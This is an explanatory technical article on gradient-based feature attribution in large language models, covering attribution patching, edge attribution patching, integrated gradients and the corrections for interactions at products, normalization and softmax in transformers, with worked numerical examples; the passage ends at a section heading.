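# Gradient-based feature attribution in large language models and its corrections for interactions

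## How a gradient assigns importance to tokens and components

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed. In a large language model, the parts of the input are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the text it processes. Researchers also measure how much the components inside the model contribute. That work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations of neural networks. For example, if a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher may want to know which words of the prompt mattered, or which internal components carried the information.

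Gradients, which deep-learning software already computes to train models, provide the estimate of each token's and component's importance that takes the least computation. One backward pass through the network gives a score for every token and every component. The scores are noisy, however, and they are too low for components that can replace one another and too high for those that the model multiplies together. Several methods, including Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), change the backward pass to correct for these interactions. Both the errors and the corrections depend on the design of the transformer, the architecture used by almost all current language models.

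### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. In each layer, two kinds of components, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), compute new vectors from the stream and add them to it. The model then converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next.

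*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes the residual stream as a central communication channel. Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. The input to a late component therefore contains one term from each earlier component, and each term counts as a connection, or edge, between the two. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied OpenAI model, as a graph with 32,000 edges. The paper studies the model's tendency to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, and its automated search kept 68 edges as the circuit, the subset of connections responsible for that behaviour.

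An attention head moves information between positions. It multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head computes attention scores by taking the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* it may draw on. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. This produces positive attention weights that sum to one, so no weight can rise unless others fall. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

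An MLP works on each position separately. In GPT-2 it consists of a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication. Newer models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma use gated MLPs, which compute two vectors from the same input and pass one through the nonlinear function. They then multiply the two entry by entry and map the product back into the stream. Attention also multiplies vectors that are both computed from the stream, namely queries and keys.

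Before the stream enters a head or an MLP, a normalization layer divides it by a factor σ that measures its overall size. Because σ depends on the whole sum, shrinking one component's output usually shrinks σ too, which increases every other component's contribution.

### Removing a part and measuring the loss

The direct way to find out whether a part matters is ablation, which means replacing its value with an alternative, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. This requires a single number for the output, chosen by the researcher and written here as *z*. For example, researchers study how models identify an indirect object using the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and *z* is usually the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

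Ablation also needs an alternative value, the counterfactual. The simplest choice is zero, but it can also be the average over a dataset or, in activation patching, a value from a second prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the model on the second prompt, saving its internal values, and then running it on the first prompt while overwriting the part under study with its saved value. The choice of second prompt determines which parts the experiment can identify. Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" identifies the parts that process the landmark, whereas using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence identifies the parts that process the language and may not affect recall of the fact. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from another prompt, arguing that zeros and averages can push the model into states that real text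 never produces.

None of these choices is neutral. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions of this kind, and that a score has meaning only relative to them. For example, the claim that a head contributed 0.7 is incomplete unless it specifies what replaced the head.

Ablation takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run. According to *AtP*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), the compute for an exhaustive sweep is proportional to the number of components. Ablating every edge takes even more runs, because a model has many more connections than components.

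### From a gradient to a score

The gradient of *z* with respect to an internal number is the rate at which *z* changes when that number changes slightly and everything else at the same level stays fixed. Backpropagation computes these rates one layer at a time, from the last layer back to the embeddings, using each layer's result to compute the result for the layer before it. One backward pass gives the gradient for every number in the model.

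A rate alone is no measure of contribution, since a number to which the output is very sensitive may have the same value in both prompts. Gradient times input therefore multiplies the rate by the distance between the actual value *u* and the counterfactual *ũ*:

score = (*u* − *ũ*) · ∂z/∂u

Suppose a component's output *u* is the vector (2, 1), its counterfactual is (1, 3) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.1). The difference is (1, −2), so the score is 1 × 0.5 + (−2) × (−0.1) = 0.7. Replacing the output with its counterfactual would therefore lower *z* by an estimated 0.7. A negative score would mean that the component lowers *z*. The estimate would be exact if *z* depended linearly on *u*.

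The formula can score either tokens or components, depending on what *u* is. If *u* is a token's embedding, the formula scores that token. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used it this way in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, which introduced GIM, with the embedding of a blank space as the counterfactual. If *u* is the output of an attention head or an MLP, the formula scores that component. Nanda proposed and named this second use in *Attribution Patching*, as a fast substitute for activation patching.

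Syed and colleagues carried the idea over to connections, as edge attribution patching (EAP). For the edge from component *i* to a later component *j*, the score in the notation of Edin and colleagues is

score(i → j) = (uᵢ − ũᵢ) · ∂z/∂hⱼ

where *uᵢ* is the output of *i* and *hⱼ* is the whole input to *j*. It may look odd that the gradient belongs to the whole input when the score belongs to one edge. The residual stream explains it. Since *hⱼ* is a sum, a small change in the term from *i* moves *hⱼ* by exactly the same amount as an equal change in any other term, so all edges that end in *j* share one gradient. They differ only in what travels along them.

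EAP thus needs one forward pass on the counterfactual prompt to save every *ũᵢ*, then one forward and one backward pass on the actual prompt. These three passes cover all edges, whereas direct ablation needs one forward pass per edge, or 32,000 for GPT-2 Small. Nanda calculated the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method takes about as much computation as four forward passes, since a backward pass takes roughly twice as much as a forward pass, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

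To obtain a circuit, Syed and colleagues sort the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keep the top *k*. For *z*, they use task-specific measures such as the logit difference. A measure of how far the altered model's predictions are from the original's would give every edge a score of zero, because it is at its minimum at the unaltered model and its gradient there is zero.

Early evidence on the accuracy of EAP's estimates was mixed. On two of three tasks, EAP did better than Conmy and colleagues' ablation-based search at recovering circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. But when Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with the results of actually patching each edge in a small model that completes Python documentation, the two agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27), and EAP estimated effects at about twice their actual size. They then gradually moved one badly misjudged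 edge from its actual value to its counterfactual value and found that the output followed a curve. EAP misjudged the effect because it extrapolates in a straight line from the slope at the starting point.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the same gap in larger models. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error in the gradient scores was between about 7% of the range of true effects, for Gemma-2-2B on a number-comparison task, and about 69%, for Pythia-410M on factual recall. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by ablation but 27th by gradient, which underestimated its effect more than fourfold. The paper attributes most of the error to the curved response of the layers after the patched component, and a second backward pass can estimate much of this error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*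 (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead ablates a small sample of components and uses the errors in their gradient scores to adjust the other scores.

Both corrections aim to estimate the effect of one component by itself. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate single-component scores do not guarantee a circuit that works when everything outside it is ablated at once. Better curvature estimates cannot solve this problem, because the circuit test measures the joint effect of those ablations.

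### One part alone, or several together

Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they match the effects of ablations on the model's output, but this definition doesn't specify which ablations to use. One can remove a single part and leave the rest in place to measure its individual effect, or remove a group of parts together and decide how much of the joint effect to assign to each. Tests of circuits remove parts together, since they replace every edge outside the circuit at once. Tests of token scores often do so too, by deleting the highest-ranked words cumulatively.

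The distinction would not matter if every part acted independently, because the joint effect would then equal the sum of the individual effects. Edin and colleagues call any departure from that sum an interaction. Two small functions show the ways an interaction can make a gradient misleading. Let *a* and *b* be two parts of a model, both with actual value 1 and counterfactual value 0, so gradient times input equals the gradient.

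The function *a* + *b* − *ab* behaves like a logical OR, since it equals 1 if either part is 1. When both parts are 1, the gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − *b* = 0, and by symmetry the gradient with respect to *b* is also 0. Removing *a* alone, by setting it to 0, leaves the output at 1, but removing both parts reduces it to 0. Each part therefore receives a score of zero even though together they account for the entire output.

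The product *ab* behaves like a logical AND when *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1. Its gradient is *b* with respect to *a* and *a* with respect to *b*, so when both inputs are 1, each gets a score of 1. Each score matches the drop in output when that input alone is set to zero. But the scores add up to 2, while setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by only 1, because removing the first already brings the product to zero. The sum *a* + *b* serves as a control. Its gradients are also 1 each, but setting both inputs to zero lowers the output by 2, which matches the total of the scores.

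| Function at a = b = 1 | Scores for a and b | Sum of scores | Loss if a alone goes | Loss if both go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| a + b − ab (OR-like) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab (AND-like) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gradient scores undercount the OR and overcount the AND only when compared with the joint loss, which is the loss from removing both parts. In every row, the score for *a* equals the loss from removing *a* alone. This match is exact because each function is linear in either variable when the other is fixed. If the scores had to add up to the joint loss, each part of the OR and each part of the AND would get one half, because the two parts are interchangeable. The gradient gives each part 0 for the OR and 1 for the AND.

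Both patterns occur in real models. The OR pattern appears as self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a removed part and hides that part's importance. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the best-known case, from the indirect-object task. If a researcher ablates one of the attention heads that copy the right name to the output, backup heads that normally contribute little make up for much of the loss. The compensation is usually incomplete, so the original head looks minor instead of irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that backups restore about 0.7 of the lost contribution, which leaves 0.3 for an ablation to detect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) concludes more broadly that methods which ablate one part at a time probably miss many causes, and that nobody knows how many.

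The AND pattern arises wherever one step needs the result of another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head first copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron then responds to the combination of the two words. Removing either the copied word or "Peace" makes the completion fail, so each looks fully responsible and the effect is counted twice. Multiplications inside attention and gated MLPs produce the same overcount on a smaller scale, many times per layer.

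Which pattern a gradient misses also depends on where one computes it. The examples above start from the actual values and remove parts, while Nanda's original version starts from the counterfactual run and puts actual values back. At *a* = *b* = 0, the gradients of the OR function are both 1 and those of the product are both 0, so the two errors are swapped. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ablation has the same asymmetry. Breaking a working run finds both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR, while restoring a broken run does the reverse. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) considers a search that restores parts one after another and keeps only those that make a visible difference. Such a search recovers just one of an AND's two inputs. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the asymmetry to classify edges. Edges that appear only when one breaks a working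 run belong to AND gates, those that appear only when one restores a broken run belong to OR gates, and those that appear both ways have effects that simply add. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the points between the two runs, so one does not have to choose which run to start from.

Whether a score should reflect individual or joint effects depends on what its user wants to know. Edin and colleagues use an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and either shot alone would be fatal. If one soldier doesn't shoot, the prisoner still dies, so testing one soldier at a time shows no effect for either. That result correctly predicts what happens if one soldier stays at home, but it is absurd as a way to assign responsibility. Edin and colleagues accept that the joint effect is the right target when the causal question is about a change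 that would disturb several interacting parts together, and that the individual effect is the right target otherwise.

Zhang and Wang tested how well GIM, which is designed to capture joint effects, predicts the effect of removing a single component. It did significantly worse than the unmodified gradient on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the error was 55% with GIM and 18% with the unmodified gradient. The test favours methods built for single removals, including Zhang and Wang's own, and they note that it does not count against GIM for circuits. But it does mean that scores designed for removing many parts at once are a poor choice for predicting what disabling one attention head will do.

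## Why raw gradients are noisy, and what averaging them repairs

Interactions are only one reason why a gradient can give a wrong estimate of a part's effect. Even for a function of one variable, which has no interactions, the slope at a single point can be a poor guide to how much the function changes over a distance. The slope may be noisy, varying so quickly that its value at any one point is nearly arbitrary. Or the function may be saturated, having levelled off before it reached that point. Averaging gradients over several points can correct both problems, as long as the points are in the right places.

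### Noise and saturation in one variable

The function *f*(*x*) = *x* + 0.1 sin(100*x*), a straight line with a small, fast ripple, shows how noisy a gradient can be. Over any step of length 1, the function rises by about 1, give or take 0.05, but its slope, 1 + 10 cos(100*x*), swings between −9 and 11 and completes a cycle every 0.063. With 0 as the counterfactual, gradient times input at *x* = 1 gives 9.6, about ten times the function's actual change of 0.95. At *x* = 1.03, the function is only 0.14 higher, but the score is −7.0.

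*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates saturation with *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays there. At *x* = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, although *f* has risen by 1 since *x* = 0. This error isn't noise, because gradient times input is 0 at every nearby point too. The OR function *a* + *b* − *ab* saturates in the same way once *b* is 1. Softmax also flattens when one attention weight is close to 1.

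### How depth shatters gradients

A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its gradient is constant within a small region of input space and jumps at the border, where a neuron switches on or off. The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied small networks with random weights, one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which the value at one input gives no information about the value at the next.

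Counting paths explains the difference. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, where each path contributes the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. Two inputs therefore have similar gradients to the extent that they activate the same paths. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that a typical input activates half the neurons in each layer and that two typical inputs both activate a quarter of them. Half the neurons active for one input are then also active for the other, so each layer halves the share of active paths that the two inputs have in common. After *L* layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^*L*, about 0.001 for ten layers.

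Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay because they add a route around the layer that is open for both inputs. This route adds 1 to both the variance and the covariance of the gradients, while the route through the layer adds 1 to the variance and only 1/2 to the covariance. The correlation is therefore multiplied by 1.5/2, or 3/4, at each layer, which is still exponential decay. The decay becomes much slower when batch normalization also rescales the input to each layer. The running sum grows with depth, so normalization divides it by larger amounts, and later layers influence the gradient less. In deep networks the correlation then falls roughly as 1/(β√*L*), where β is a factor that multiplies each layer's output before the addition.

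| Network | How the correlation falls with depth *L* | Correlation at 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 1/2^*L* | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Skip connections only | (3/4)^*L* | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 1 | roughly as 1/√*L* | 0.1 |
| Skip connections and batch normalization, β = 0.1 | roughly as 1/√*L* | 0.7 |

A transformer is similar in that its residual stream acts as a skip connection and a normalization layer precedes each component. By analogy, its gradients should be uneven but far from white noise. The theorems don't establish this, because they apply only to ReLU networks at the start of training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds.

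The evidence from trained language models is indirect. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) names both saturation and shattering as faults of raw gradients. In its tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the plain gradient identified important tokens about as badly as random guessing, but this result doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Zhang and Wang's correction for components is more informative. It estimates much of the error with a second backward pass, which would be unlikely to work if the gradient changed erratically at small scales. So for internal components, smooth curvature probably causes more error than noise does.

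### SmoothGrad: averaging in a neighbourhood

If the gradient fluctuates around a sensible value, the obvious remedy is to average it over nearby inputs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed this for image classifiers:

SmoothGrad(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σₖ ∇*f*(*x* + εₖ)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over *n* copies of the input, each with independent Gaussian noise εₖ of standard deviation σ added. This requires *n* forward and *n* backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues motivated the method by tracking the gradient for a single pixel along a very short line between two images. The gradient changed greatly, even though the images looked identical to a human and the classifier labelled every image on the line correctly.

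In the ripple example, noise with σ = 0.03 reduces the swing in the slope from ±10 to ±0.11, so the smoothed slope is close to 1 everywhere. Noise with σ = 0.01 is too narrow for the ripple and leaves a swing of ±6. Even with σ = 0.03, an average over 50 random samples has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope being estimated, and reducing the error to 0.1 takes 5,000 samples.

Smilkov and colleagues got good results with σ at 10% to 20% of the pixel value range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye, because nobody knows the correct attribution for an image, and they offered their explanation of the noise as a conjecture. The added noise also pushes some values outside the valid range of the input, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) estimates that these values can account for up to 12.6% of a SmoothGrad map.

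SmoothGrad doesn't correct saturation unless the noise is very wide. At *x* = 2 in the saturation example, noise with σ = 0.2 almost never reaches the sloping part of the function below *x* = 1, so the average slope is still about 0. Even σ = 1 only raises it to 0.16.

### Integrated gradients: averaging along a path

Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, takes its average over the whole distance between the counterfactual *x̃* and the actual input *x*:

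IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x̃ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x̃* + α(*x* − *x̃*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is computed moves in a straight line from *x̃* to *x*. In practice, one runs a forward and a backward pass at each of *m* evenly spaced points on this line, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by *x* − *x̃*. In the saturation example with counterfactual 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in *f*.

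This is an instance of a general property called completeness, which means that the scores of all features add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x̃*). It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. Completeness also holds for the ripple function, where the exact score for *x* = 1 is 0.95. But it holds only for the exact integral, and a sum over a few points can be far off. For the ripple, five points give 0.08, 20 give 1.1 and 100 give 0.95. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They recommend checking the total and adding points if it is off.

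IG also gives the expected answer for the simplest interactions, OR (*a* + *b* − *ab*) and AND (*ab*). The line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both variables equal α at every point. The gradient with respect to *a* is 1 − α for OR and α for AND. Both average to one half along the line, so IG gives each variable half of the joint effect.

The division isn't always so even. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(*a*, *b*), with *a* = 1, *b* = 3 and zeros as the counterfactual. On the straight line, *a* is the smaller number, so IG gives *a* the whole score of 1 and *b* nothing, even though setting *b* alone to zero would also reduce the output to 0. The Shapley value averages over all orders of switching features from counterfactual to actual, and gives each variable one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.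 IG also divides up a joint effect without showing that it was joint, and they acknowledge that their method does not address interactions between features.

DeepLIFT, an earlier method, avoids flat regions with a single backward pass. At each nonlinear function, it replaces the slope with the change in output divided by the change in input between the counterfactual and actual runs. In the saturation example, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the ratio is one half and the score for *x* is again 1. But these ratios do not always obey the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function in different ways can receive different scores. IG cannot have this problem because it depends only on the function. According to Sarpong and Commey, the main version of DeepLIFT approaches IG as the distance between input and counterfactual shrinks.

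The straight line from the embedding of "key" to that of "keys" runs almost entirely through points that belong to no token, because a model's vocabulary is a finite set of isolated points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In contrast, a line from a black image to a photograph passes through darker versions of the photograph, which are still images. The model can process the points between tokens, because its layers accept any vector, but no text in its training produced them. The vector of zeros, a common counterfactual, is not a token either. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. They worry that the mixed inputs used for Shapley values could distort the scores if they differ too much from the training data, and the same concern applies to blended embeddings. Completeness does not rule out this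 distortion, because the scores add up to the correct total however the model behaves along the line.

### Integrated gradients for circuits

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined IG with edge attribution patching to form EAP-IG. The score of an edge keeps the difference between the actual and counterfactual outputs of the earlier component, but it averages the gradient over blends of the two prompts:

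score(i → j) = (uᵢ − ũᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂z/∂hⱼ, with the gradient taken at input *x̃* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x̃*)

Here *x* and *x̃* are the token embeddings of the two prompts, which must match position by position, and *k* runs from 1 to *m*. The last point is the actual prompt, so *m* = 1 is ordinary EAP. Hanna and colleagues use *m* = 5, which takes about five times as much computation. With blending, edges can also be scored by how far the predictions move from the original model's, which ordinary EAP cannot do. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that people often judge circuits by this same measure.

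Completeness does not hold for the edges inside the model. The embeddings move in a straight line, but the internal activations they produce follow a curve, and the formula multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference as if the activations had moved evenly. A variant by Marks and colleagues blends component outputs instead of embeddings. If all of a layer's outputs move together in a straight line, completeness holds for that layer, so the scores add up to the effect of replacing all those outputs. The variant repeats the procedure from layer to layer, so deeper models require more computation. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as their own version.

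They tested EAP-IG on GPT-2 Small with six tasks, measuring what share of the model's performance each circuit preserved. The difference from EAP was largest where EAP missed an essential connection. On the task of choosing a verb that agrees with "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits preserved none of the performance until they contained 1,000 edges, whereas EAP-IG gave a high score to the essential connection from the embeddings to the first MLP. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on actually patching each edge quickly passed 0.8.

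EAP-IG finds better circuits than EAP, but only partly because it estimates the effect of each edge more accurately. Its scores correlated more strongly with the measured effects on every task, but its total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all edges was closer to the measured ranking. EAP-IG was better mainly at identifying the top 50 or so edges. Most edges barely matter for any given task, so a method can rank them badly and still find a good circuit.

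### What completeness does not guarantee

Scores that add up to the right total can still mislead about how the output changes near the actual input. Suppose the input is *x* = 1 and the counterfactual is *x* = 0. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*, and let *g* rise from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1.5 at *x* = 0.5, then fall to 1 at *x* = 1, where its slope is −1. Any complete method must give *x* a score of 1 for both functions, because both increase by 1 between the counterfactual and the input. The score therefore doesn't show whether a small increase in *x* would raise or lower the output. The plain gradient does, since it is 1 for *f* and −1 for *g*.

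Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024). Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves within some distance of its actual value while the others stay fixed, and must decide between two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls". If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, and the counterfactual lies outside that neighbourhood, no rule for deciding from the scores alone can guarantee better results than random guessing.

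The guarantee must hold for every model in the class, so the theorem does not establish that IG fails on a particular trained network. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. IG satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, but they do not answer the user's question. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to summarize the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem does not rule out guarantees for linear models, or for the gradient when the change is infinitesimally small. It also does not cover direct experiments, such as running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

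Circuit tests replace components with their counterfactual values, whereas the theorem is about small changes to them. In the one-variable example, the score of 1 equals the effect of that replacement for both functions. With many components, completeness guarantees only that the scores sum to the effect of replacing all of them, which doesn't determine which subset would preserve the model's behaviour.

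Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that a method could optimize directly for the task at hand, and Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Matryoshka Attribution* as a way to do this. Each training step picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the *k* highest-scoring components and blends the others towards their counterfactual values. It then adjusts the scores so that the model's output stays closer to the original. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing and completeness does not apply. The method is still closely related to IG. Arora and colleagues prove that a single step of plain gradient descent from equal scores gives, in expectation, a form of IG with the average score subtracted. Further training lets the scores account for which other components remain in place, but it takes many more passes than IG, with 5,000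 training steps in some of their experiments. The method also produces one ranking for a whole dataset instead of an explanation of a single output.

### Measuring interactions with second derivatives

In principle, one could measure interactions directly instead of dividing up their effects. The second derivative with respect to *a* and *b* measures how the slope for *a* changes as *b* changes. It is 0 for the sum *a* + *b*, 1 for the product *ab* (AND) and −1 for *a* + *b* − *ab* (OR), so its sign distinguishes AND from OR. Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek and colleagues, applies IG to IG's own scores, which averages these second derivatives between the counterfactual and the actual input.

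Computing every pairwise interaction is difficult because there are so many pairs. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small form about 528 million. A second backward pass, taken through the gradient, gives the interactions of one part with all the others, so a full table needs a separate pass for every part. Averaging along a path multiplies the number of passes by the number of points on the path. Second derivatives also amplify noise. In the ripple example, the slope swings between −9 and 11, but the second derivative swings between −1,000 and 1,000, so it would need far more averaging.

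Even a full table would cover only pairs, but three or more components can also depend on one another. Arora and colleagues note that a complete account requires intervening on every subset of components, which takes 2^*n* forward passes for *n* components, or about a trillion for 40.

The alternative to averaging is to use knowledge of the architecture to change the backpropagation rules. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that do this from methods that average over noisy samples. In a transformer, many interactions arise at identifiable operations, such as the multiplication in a gated MLP, the division in a normalization layer and the softmax in attention. Changing the rule at each of these operations still requires only one backward pass.

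## Products: when one input is counted twice

A transformer layer with a gated MLP contains three products in which both factors depend on the layer's input. Attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. The MLP multiplies its gate, the vector that has gone through the nonlinear function, by a second vector called the projection. GPT-2's MLPs have no gate, so its layers contain only the two attention products. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many alternative MLPs, also multiply each MLP's output by a weight that depends on the input, which adds a fourth product.

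Gradient times input can count the same change twice when two factors that both depend on the input are multiplied together. It is exact for multiplication by a learned matrix, because the matrix is the same for every prompt and the output changes in proportion to the input.

### The product rule

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which every vector is a single number. The stream is *X* = 3, the query weight is 4 and the key weight is 5. The query is therefore 12, the key is 15 and the attention score *A* is 12 × 15 = 180. Replacing *X* with a counterfactual of 0 lowers the attention score to 0, so the true change is 180. By the product rule of calculus, the gradient has one term for each factor:

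∂A/∂X = 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120

Multiplying by *X* = 3 gives an estimate of 360, twice the true change. The term 4 × 15 measures the effect of *X* through the query with the key held at 15, and 12 × 5 measures its effect through the key with the query held at 12. Setting *X* to 0 through either path alone would lower the attention score from 180 to 0, so adding the two effects counts the same 180 twice. The AND function has the same problem, except that its excess is split between two inputs instead of all going to one.

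The size of the error depends on how far the factors move. If Δq and Δk are the differences between the actual and counterfactual values of the query *q* and the key *k*, then

true change = kΔq + qΔk − ΔqΔk

Gradient times input gives only the first two terms. It omits the interaction, ΔqΔk, which equals 12 × 15 = 180 in the example. The interaction hardly matters for small changes. If *X* falls from 3 to 2.9, the attention score falls by 11.8, compared with a gradient estimate of 12.

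### Dividing the credit equally

Gradient norm, one of GIM's three corrections, divides the gradient by 2 at each of the three products without changing the forward pass. This turns the estimate of 360 into the correct 180. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) gives a simple way to program this, which is to replace the product with half of itself plus half of a copy that the software treats as a constant. The sum has the same value as the original product but half the gradient. *RelP* uses this only for gated MLPs. In attention, it treats the attention weights as constants, so only the values vary and the gradient doesn't need halving. Queries and keys therefore get no credit.

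The rule comes from *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), which calls it the uniform rule. *AttnLRP* is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the output's value back through the network. At each operation, LRP divides the credit for the result among the inputs, usually keeping the total constant. For a product of *N* factors, the uniform rule gives each factor 1/*N* of the credit. Dividing each factor's gradient by *N* has the same effect, because gradient times input for any one factor equals the whole product (12 × 15 for the query and 15 × 12 for the key).

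Achtibat and colleagues derive the equal division in two ways. One is a Taylor decomposition, which replaces the product with a linear approximation at the actual values. For the query and key, this approximation is 180 + 180 − 180, with one term for each factor and a constant that belongs to neither. Dividing the constant equally between the factors leaves each with 180 − 90 = 90. Dropping the constant and rescaling the other two terms to sum to 180 gives the same result.

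The other derivation uses the Shapley value, with zero as the counterfactual for every factor. If the query switches from 0 to 12 first, the product stays at 0 until the key switches to 15, so the key gets all 180. In the opposite order, the query gets all 180, so each factor averages 90 across the two orders. With *N* factors, the last one to switch gets the full credit, and each factor comes last in 1/*N* of the orders.

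Real attention adds up many products, so credit must also be divided among the terms of the sum. Suppose a head attends to two positions with weights 0.75 and 0.25 and values 12 and 4. Its output is 9 + 1 = 10. If the credit for this output is 10, the rule assigns 9 to the first term and 1 to the second, in proportion to their size. It then halves each amount, so the weight 0.75 and the value 12 get 4.5 each, and the weight 0.25 and the value 4 get 0.5 each. The total is still 10, and Achtibat and colleagues prove that the total would double without the halving.

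### Counterfactuals other than zero

The Shapley derivation depends on the counterfactual being zero. Experiments on circuits usually take counterfactuals from a second prompt, where queries and keys have ordinary values. In the example, if *X* falls from 3 to 2 instead of 0, the attention score falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. Gradient times input estimates 120, an error of 20, while halving it gives 60, an error of 40. For counterfactuals between 0 and 3, halving improves the estimate only when the counterfactual is below 1.5. Integrated gradients gives exactly 100, because the gradient falls evenly from 120 at *X* = 3 to 80 at *X* = 2 and averages 100.

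An attention weight can't have a counterfactual of zero, because softmax never produces a zero. If every attention score is zero, each of *n* positions gets a weight of 1/*n*. Suppose a position's weight is 0.8, with a counterfactual of 0.5, and its value is 10, with a counterfactual of 0. Replacing both with their counterfactuals lowers their product from 8 to 0. Shapley attribution gives the value 6.5, the average of 10 × 0.5 and 10 × 0.8, and gives the weight 1.5. The uniform rule gives each of them 4.

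In gated MLPs, halving can be wrong even when the input's counterfactual is zero, because the gate goes through a nonlinear function (SiLU in Llama models) before the multiplication. With SiLU and a gate input of 1, gradient times input credits the gate with 1.27 times the product and the projection with 1 times the product, so half the total is 13% too high. At a gate input of −1, the gate gets only 0.27 times the product, so half the total is 37% too low. AttnLRP avoids this error by passing all the credit for the nonlinear function's output to its input.

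### Components that supply only one factor

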